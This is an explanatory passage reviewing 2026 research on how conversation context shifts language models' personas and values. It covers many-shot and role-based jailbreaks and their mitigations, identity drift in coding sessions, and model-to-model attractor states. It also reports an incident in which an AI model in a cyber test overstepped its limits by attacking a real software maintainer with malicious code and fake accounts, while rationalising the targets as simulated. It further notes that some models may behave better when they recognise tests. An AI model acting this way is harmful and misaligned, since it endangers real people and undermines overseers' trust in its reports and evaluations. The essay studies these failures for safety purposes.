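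This activation capping cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping and the same user messages, Qwen answered the claims about AI consciousness more cautiously, and Llama suggested that the distressed user seek contact with other people.

Capping acts only while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not trained resistance, unlike the fine-tuning that lowered the rate of change in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment. But it corrects the model during a conversation. Pope says evolution never made this kind of intervention, so the comparison with inherited limits does not cover capping.

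Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant role. They tested open models without reasoning switched on, and none was a frontier model. Developers may have tied newer models to the role more firmly.

### Harmful examples and one refusal

Repeated contrary examples have a more clearly cumulative effect. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed between 1 and 16 examples of harmful questions and answers before a harmful request. They tracked how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct represented the request internally, using a map fitted to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

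After one example, the request still lay among the harmful requests on the map, and the models refused it. It moved steadily across the map after 2, 4 and 8 examples, and after 16 it lay among the harmless requests. The paper explains this movement as temporary gradient descent, but the measurements do not depend on that explanation. Because the models stopped refusing, the change affected their values as well as their role or style.

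Adding one fixed example of a refusal after the request restored the models' refusals. If every example carried equal weight in the odds formula, one refusal could cancel only one harmful answer, so this refusal must have counted for much more, perhaps because it came last or because it matched what safety training had taught. Either way, the harmful answers had suppressed the trained behaviour without removing it.

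### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding session, in which a model may edit files and run programs for hours. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy. This let them test a model many times without changing the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

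Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. After filler, a model typically answered that it had no preferences, but after a real session the same model might pick Python and explain why. Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed.

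The drift appeared early and did not build up. Its average change was also close to zero across 169 compactions, in which the software replaced the older part of a session with a summary to save space. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the drift seems to come from reading real coding work in general rather than from the history of one session.

These results measure style and stated preferences, and a model can name a favourite language without becoming less honest. The models' answers to direct questions about their identity stayed close to the standard ones. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165, but five judges disagreed about the direction of the effect, and their pooled estimate was only about 1 per cent of the scale. All 23 models were continuing a transcript that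 Claude had produced, so for most of them the main test shows how another model's writing affects them.

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the drift with a short exchange of about 78 tokens. They reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then showed it how to answer with a single computer command. Scores on the personal questions rose almost to the maximum, unsurprisingly, because the reminder practically gave the model the answer that the judge would score highly.

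A better test used four answer formats that the reminder exchange had not demonstrated. Models followed these formats 8.1 percentage points more often after the exchange, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of identity worked just as well. The reminder had interrupted the session's influence on format, and there is no sign that restoring the model's identity helped.

A September 2026 extension tested newer models. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any other model. GPT-6 barely drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Newer models therefore do not all hold the standard assistant style more firmly than older ones, although this is weak evidence of how firmly they hold their values.

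### Conversations between models

When no human sets tasks, a conversation's direction depends on the models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a claim and the other to oppose it. The debates paired a model with either a copy of itself or a different model.

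The debates between copies started alike but settled into patterns typical of each model, which the researchers call attractor states. These patterns appeared whatever the topic, even when neither copy had a side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, often began to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 remained argumentative.

When different models talked to each other, they usually became more alike, but some changed much more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual pattern, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

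These are mostly changes of style. The researchers also had the models report their stance on the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral from either side, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a claim came to support it. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance. Stances are closer to values than style is, but these were assigned by a prompt, so a model that softened its stance had not necessarily moved away from anything it learned in training.

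When conversations on many different topics reach a similar end, the pattern resembles canalization, though the stable endpoint may not be one that developers wanted. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Developers are unlikely to have trained the model to do this. Training can evidently leave a model with strong tendencies that appear only after many turns, in a setting its developers may not have tested.

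### Characters that fade back to the default

Characters assigned in a prompt can also drift, often back towards the trained assistant. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, and four AI judges rated how strongly the student's messages showed ADHD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

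| Help given during the conversation | Score after 4 turns | Score after 28 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full description repeated, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Specific correction whenever the score had moved too far | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The study measured how well the model kept to its assigned role. The character faded even though the original instructions remained in the context window throughout. To produce the specific corrections, a second model compared the first model's recent behaviour with the target and wrote a few sentences about what to change. These corrections slowed the decline by 87 per cent once they could take effect, but no method stopped it.

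A falling score does not prove that the models were returning to their trained default. A student who has already described a distracting lesson may move on to other topics, and the friend's later messages did not mention the assigned character. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models returned to their default responses as conversations grew longer, but they did not test this themselves.

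Lu and colleagues offer a more direct example. They told Qwen to play a broker who helps clients trade on inside information, and its activations moved far from the assistant end. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and its activations gradually returned to the assistant's normal range. Its values partly returned too. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in about half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

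Qwen's return to its trained character is as hard to interpret as the ewes' return in Kendrick's experiment. Ordinary questions are themselves evidence that a helpful assistant should answer, so training may not be the only reason the model returned.

Still, drift toward the trained assistant and drift away from it can have the same explanation. The weights affect every token, while later text can dilute the influence of a description at the start of a conversation. The model tends to return to the trained assistant when the later text is neutral, but can drift away from it when that text is emotional or full of harmful examples. In terms of the odds formula, training seems to have given the assistant very high starting odds without making the model insensitive to later evidence. This is an inference from several studies, none of which estimated both quantities.

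### A case in which facts did not change conduct

Leins and colleagues note that models can describe an assigned character correctly when asked, even after it has faded from their behaviour. A much more serious gap between answers and actions appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was meant to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

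Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. During the attack, it often described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

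To test whether this mistaken belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its code and replaced the earlier history with a summary. They then inserted up to 16 statements into the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. Some copies of the model continued the task, and others answered direct questions about it.

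After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The study measured values through the model's conduct. Someone who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that the new facts had corrected it. The result also makes resistance harder to use as a measure of success. Resistance is useful when the context is misleading, but here the context was accurate and the model needed to act on it.

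The summary did have some effect on the model. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An instruction worked far better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion. Three failures are still troubling, though developers normally put such instructions in the main prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably.

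Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a file of instructions for AI coding tools showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the view that the target was simulated. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, without new evidence for this.

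They suggest that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check. This explanation would fit Pope's view that training mainly affects a model's behaviour in circumstances similar to those it was trained in. It would also weaken the claim that developers can aim training precisely at a value, because training a model to recognise harm would not be enough to make it avoid causing harm. Alternatively, the history of the task may have pushed the model towards finishing the attack. Every replay began with the attack already under way, so the experiment cannot show what the model would have done if it had known the facts from the start.

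The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which models had already failed at a hacking task and could attack an outsider to get past the obstacle.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
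| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Since the scenarios were the same, the differences must come from the models, but not all of them reflect better values. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results were fabricated, so its behaviour in a real setting is hard to predict.

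The drop from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret, because the later models mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic may have improved the later models' values, or those models may have behaved better because they recognised the test.
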